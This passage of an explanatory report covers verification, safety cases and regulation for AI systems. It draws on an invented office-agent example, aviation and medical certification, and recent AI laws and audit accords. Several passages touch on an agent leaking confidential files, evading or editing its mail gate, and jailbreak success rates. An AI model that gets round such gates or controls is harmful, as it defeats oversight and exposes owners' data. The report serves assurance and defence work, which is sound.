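| Model | Does it cover a staff address that forwards mail to an outsider? | No, the model stops at the staff address |
| Assumptions | Does it hold if an attacker controls what the agent writes? | Yes, if the agent can't edit the lists or avoid the gate |
| Abstractions | Does it cover a labelled file that someone has zipped? | No, if the gate only compares fingerprints |
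| Match with the deployed system | Does it cover the gate after yesterday's update? | Only if someone has proved the new version |

The correct answer to at least one question has to be "yes". Otherwise, a reader who distrusts every certificate would get full marks. Such a reader is safer than one who trusts too easily, but would also reject good evidence.

### A trial that would measure usability

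A proper study would test writing, running and reading separately, because different people do these jobs. The researchers would build the systems themselves and hide known faults in some of them, so that every decision has a right answer. One possible design, which is a proposal and not something anyone has run, looks like this:

| Job | Participants | Task | Comparison group | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
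| Writing | Managers who own a rule, each paired with an engineer | Turn five plain-language rules into specifications | Pairs who write ordinary tests for the same rules | Share of 100 hidden examples sorted as the manager intended |
| Running | Engineers with no background in proof | Check ten systems, five of them faulty, with a verification tool | Engineers with the same hours for ordinary testing | Share of faulty systems passed, and of good ones rejected |
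| Reading | Managers, operators and regulators | Approve or refuse systems on the basis of certificates | Readers of ordinary test reports on the same systems | Share of correct decisions |

The researchers should assign people to groups at random and recruit from staff lists instead of asking for volunteers, who tend to be keener than their colleagues. They should also record time, confidence and requests for help. They have to keep people who don't finish in the results. If 20 engineers try a tool and only the eight fastest finish, in three hours on average, reporting only that average is misleading because it leaves out the other 12.

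The sample can be calculated in advance. To detect a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, with 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of success, each group needs about

n = 7.8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If half of those who read test reports decide correctly and the researchers hope that certificates raise this to 70 percent, they need about 90 people per group. Detecting a rise to only 60 percent takes about 380. At an hour each, the smaller reading trial would need 180 person-hours. The trials of writing and running would cost more, because each participant would need days instead of an hour.

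Regulators are the hardest people to recruit, and a study may not be able to find 90 of them. Fewer regulators could each judge several cases, but repeated answers from one person add less information than answers from new people. If 20 regulators each read 12 certificates, and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.3, their 240 decisions are equivalent to about 56 independent ones (240 / (1 + 11 × 0.3)), which is still far more than anyone has now.

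A single session also can't show whether companies will keep running the check once it is no longer new to them. The researchers could give the same companies an updated agent six months later and see which ones run the check again without a reminder.

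## Certification, safety cases and legal requirements

A regulator, a buyer or the office agent's owner eventually has to stop collecting evidence and decide whether people may use the system. Engineers in several older industries make that decision with a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Railways and nuclear plants use them too.

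### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result or a proof, establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, and writers often leave it out because it seems obvious. Many engineers now also record defeaters, which are specific reasons why the claim might be false or the evidence might not support it.

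A small part of the office agent's safety case might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The March version leaks a confidential file in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary requests |
| Evidence | 3,330 requests from real use without a detected leak, and an oracle that caught 90 percent of planted leaks |
| Argument | A higher leak rate would have produced a detected leak at least 95 percent of the time, and future requests will resemble these |
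| Recorded doubt | The team that built the oracle also wrote the planted leaks, so they may be easier to catch than real ones |

The company can answer a doubt with more evidence, narrow the claim, or accept the doubt openly. Here it could ask someone outside the team to write new leaks to plant. If the oracle caught only 75 percent of those, the company would need about 4,000 clean requests to support the same claim.

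Some engineers express confidence as the fraction of recorded doubts they have answered, such as eight out of ten. This measure is easy to read but also easy to distort, because a trivial doubt counts as much as a fatal one, and splitting an answered doubt into three raises the score.

### Combining five claims

A safety case usually needs several claims to be true at once. Suppose the office agent's case rests on one claim for each of five stages: the training data contained no confidential files, the declared training run produced the weights, the leak rate was below the limit in testing, the tested model is the one now running, and the latest update made nothing worse. The company is 95 percent confident in each claim. The chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so

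P(all five hold) ≥ 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75

If five claims each have a 95 percent probability of being true and their errors are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. It rises to 95 percent, the highest possible, if a single mistake would falsify all five claims together. It is at least 75 percent however the errors are related, provided the five separate figures are right.

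The confidence figures in a safety case may measure different things. A 95 percent confidence limit from a leak test describes how often the method gives a correct limit, while 95 percent confidence in a training record is somebody's degree of belief. Adding them together is a judgement that the safety case should record.

To reach 95 percent confidence overall without assuming the claims are independent, the company needs 99 percent confidence in each claim. For the leak test with a perfect oracle, that means about 4,600 clean requests instead of 3,000. Adding up the doubt in each claim becomes useless for long arguments, because with 100 claims at 99 percent each, the lower bound on overall confidence is zero.

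Redundant evidence can increase confidence in a safety case. If either of two safeguards would be enough to prevent a leak, and a company is 95 percent confident in each, the chance that both fail is 0.25 percent when their errors are independent. It can be as high as 5 percent if they share a weakness, such as the same incomplete list of confidential files.

### Templates and automated safety cases

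Traditional safety cases assume that engineers specified the system, know how it can fail, and can freeze it after approval. Lee and colleagues explain why AI violates these assumptions. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, there is often no right answer to test against, and a supplier may update the model without telling the company that relies on it.

The templates that Lee and colleagues published in January 2026 offer standard forms of claim, argument and evidence, together with four patterns for recurring problems, including updates and decisions based on a risk threshold. The team applied the approach to one real case, an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. The best bid can't be known for certain, so the usual argument in such situations is that the system is no worse than what it replaces. Lee and colleagues point out that the old process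 may never have been certified. Equal error rates can also hide an important difference. If officials wrongly reject 8 percent of good bids at random and the software wrongly rejects 8 percent that all come from small firms, the software is no worse on average but treats small firms worse.

One case study shows that people can fill in the templates for a real system. To find out whether the templates expose faults that an ordinary review misses, researchers would have to compare the two.

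*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes a way to automate more of the work. Developers who release new models every week can't rewrite a long document each time, so the Composable Assurance Framework stores each safety claim as a machine-readable record. A record has six entries: the property, a plain description, the metric, the measured value, the evidence and the context. The evidence includes a cryptographic hash of the file the claim covers. In Zhao's example, an image classifier keeps 85 percent accuracy under a particular attack, and the context names the classifier's design, the dataset and the software version.

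Three kinds of rule then connect the records.

- Propagation carries a claim through a change. "This dataset contains no personal data" can't simply pass to a model trained on it, so it becomes a score for how well the model resists attempts to extract training data.
- Aggregation combines claims about components.
- Dependency makes one claim valid only if others are. A system that looks up documents counts as truthful only if its data have a certificate and it finds the right document often enough.

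A release policy checks the resulting network of claims and blocks any version that falls short. Zhao tested a prototype on one case, a system that retrieves documents before it answers, and the prototype blocked releases that broke the policy. This shows that the prototype enforces the rules people gave it, but those rules can be wrong. One of Zhao's examples combines two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 into a voting system and gives the system the lower score. That score is meant to be conservative, but it can be too high. The two models might both be robust on as few as 40 percent of inputs (0.8 + 0.6 − 1), and if the vote goes wrong whenever only one of them is robust, the system scores 0.4.

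The thresholds need the same scrutiny. An example policy in the paper requires a score above 0.95 for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. If a score of 0.95 meant that each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 59 attempts.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has objected for years that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers try to show that their system is unsafe.

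Much of the support for the objection comes from the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave called "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his official review in 2009. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years, and the contractor had left 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified.

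Defenders of safety cases reply that independent reviewers and recorded counter-arguments can correct the bias. A safety case at least gives critics an argument to challenge, which test reports alone don't. But the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had signed off the work without checking it properly. Recording counter-arguments can also become a formality if the writers list only those they can answer. It would probably help if reviewers wrote their own counter-arguments before reading the developer's.

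Two reviewers working separately can also show roughly how many flaws both have missed. If one finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, and six of these are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. The true number is likely to be higher, because both reviewers will tend to find the obvious flaws. Software inspectors have used this method for decades, but there seem to be no such estimates for AI safety cases.

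### Neural networks in aircraft

Aviation authorities accept ordinary software partly because of how engineers developed it. Under DO-178C, the main standard, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it. For the most critical software, they also show that their tests exercised every condition that can change a decision. However, nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights in a neural network.

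The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a substitute called learning assurance. For a camera system that recognises runways, it works roughly like this:

1. Engineers define the operating conditions, such as the runways, weather and distances at which the system has to work.
2. They collect pictures, show that these cover the conditions, and keep separate sets for training, tuning and final testing.
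3. They train the network and test it on pictures it has not seen.
4. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's hardware and verify the converted version.
5. They check the complete system against its requirements, with independent checks on the data and the training.

EASA's 2024 guidance covers neural networks that assist pilots or work alongside them and whose weights stay fixed after approval. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first detailed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation.

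EASA accepts process records, test results and mathematical analysis, and it wants a quantified limit on how much worse a network may do on new data. A standard formula gives a sense of the difficulty. To know an error rate to within t, with a chance of at most δ of being wrong, engineers need about

n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

independent test pictures. With δ at 5 percent, a margin of one percentage point takes about 18,400 pictures, and a tenth of a point takes 1.8 million. Neither comes near one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, so the argument has to rely on the rest of the aircraft, including monitors, backup systems and the pilot. Engineers and EASA still have to judge how much these contribute, and whether the list of operating conditions left anything out.

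SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, have been turning similar ideas into a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Their working groups started in 2019, and the standard was still a draft in 2025. No authority appears to have approved a neural network for an airliner function whose failure could be catastrophic.

Regulators have accepted the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS Xa, which looks up its advice in tables that engineers calculate in advance. The ACAS Xu neural networks began as an attempt to compress a similar table from more than two gigabytes to less than three megabytes. Proof tools now settle every standard case on these networks. The networks are among the most thoroughly verified in existence, but they remain a research benchmark.

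### Medical updates approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved many medical devices that use machine learning, and it allows manufacturers to update them under a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future updates in this plan when it first applies for approval. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release those updates without applying again. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for this in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

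A plan has three parts. The first lists the changes, for example retraining software that finds lung nodules so that it works with a new type of scanner. The second is a protocol for carrying them out. It sets rules for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, and it fixes the pass marks in advance. The third weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and together. An update can't be released under the plan if it misses its pass mark or gives the device a new purpose.

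Caption Guidance, which helps people take ultrasound pictures of the heart, received approval with such a plan in 2020. The evidence included a test with the intended users, which is rare in AI verification. Akhil Narang and colleagues had eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scan 240 patients with the software's help. In 98.8 percent of patients, the pictures were good enough for specialists to judge the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber.

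The FDA sets no universal pass mark. The manufacturer proposes one for each device, and reviewers judge whether it is strict enough and whether the test patients resemble the patients the device will be used on. If the pass mark allows each update to be one percentage point worse than the version before it, a device that finds 90 percent of nodules could find only 80 percent after ten updates. Jean Feng and colleagues, who study approval rules for such devices, call this bio-creep. Comparing every update with the original version instead limits the total loss to one point, apart from statistical error.

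The procedure suits devices that do one task and can be checked against known correct answers. A company could adapt it for the office agent by agreeing in advance which updates may go live after a new leak test. That would be harder with a rented model, because the supplier controls the updates.

### What the AI laws require

The laws on general-purpose AI contain plenty of numbers, but these mostly determine who has to comply and by when.

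| Law | What developers have to show | Numbers it sets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, suitable data, records, human oversight, and "appropriate" accuracy and robustness | Duties start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluations, including adversarial tests, and measures to reduce serious risks | Presumed to apply above 10²⁵ training operations |
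| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, risk assessments at release, and incident reports | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties; 15 days to report |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework and incident reports | $500 million in annual revenue; 72 hours to report |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit | One audit a year from 2028 |

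None of them sets a maximum acceptable probability of harm. SB 53 comes closest, since it defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems through an amendment that took effect in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The European Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards weren't ready. Those standards matter because the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy without defining it. Providers of many high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, without an outside body. For the most powerful general-purpose models, an official code of practice asks developers to define their own levels of risk and explain which levels they accept.

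California leaves similar choices to developers. A large developer has to publish the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. It faces penalties if it breaks its own framework, which gives it a reason to keep the framework vague. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends the general approach on the grounds that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad practice, while waiting leaves people exposed. The law therefore starts by making companies disclose evidence and letting government bodies check it. That is a reasonable start, but the report concedes that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Without common measurements, outsiders could read two developers' frameworks and still be unable to tell whose model is safer.

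New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the system around it and of the company's governance. Testing the model gives the most direct view of dangerous abilities, but audits of the system and governance cover more and stay valid for longer, because risk increasingly depends on the company's controls. For example, the office agent's safety depends more on its mail gate than on its refusals. But a company could pass a governance audit by carefully following a weak policy.

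A numerical limit would be hard to write into law, because the law would also have to specify everything that the measured rate depends on, including the oracle and the choice of requests. Lawmakers could start with narrower properties, such as whether an agent pays money to an unapproved account, where a simple program can serve as the oracle.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in the US Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations for verification. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside companies and hold models to government standards. Most of its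 measures would take 18 months to come into force, and office agents may have changed several times by then.

### Voluntary audits and a standards body

On September 29, 2026, the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord includes internal controls, an independent auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

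Each company has since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by January 31, 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors may start work a month before the standards exist, and the audits have no deadline. The companies also choose their own auditors, and the Nimrod's adviser showed that being independent on paper isn't enough. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but those auditors have shared accounting rules and a legal duty to the public.

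Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a shared rule-maker, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The comparison is generous, because brokers generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies intend to launch their body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

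According to 李's Chinese account of that reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Its planners hadn't decided whether it should run tests itself or how it would share work with CAISI, the US government's testing centre. They didn't expect Meta or many developers of open models to take part in the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry feared that the standards would shut out competitors. Accrediting auditors may be the most useful of these functions, especially if candidates have to find planted faults to qualify.

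Britain's AI Security Institute is also working on standards without legal force. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on October 12, argues that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now appear while developers are still building a model. The institute wants to help companies establish best practice that could later inform formal standards. It isn't seeking to impose requirements, and has little power to do so alone. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute can't legally compel a company to share a model and depends on goodwill.

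Work on shared methods has made some progress. An international network of such institutes, with ten members including the EU and the United States, completed its first guidance on evaluation in July, according to the institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). OpenAI has also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

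The hardest parts of these schemes are still missing. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, June 2026) proposes a federal framework that would build on the state laws and strengthen CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, found that the blueprint gives far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on measurement methods, thresholds and the institutions that would do the assessing.
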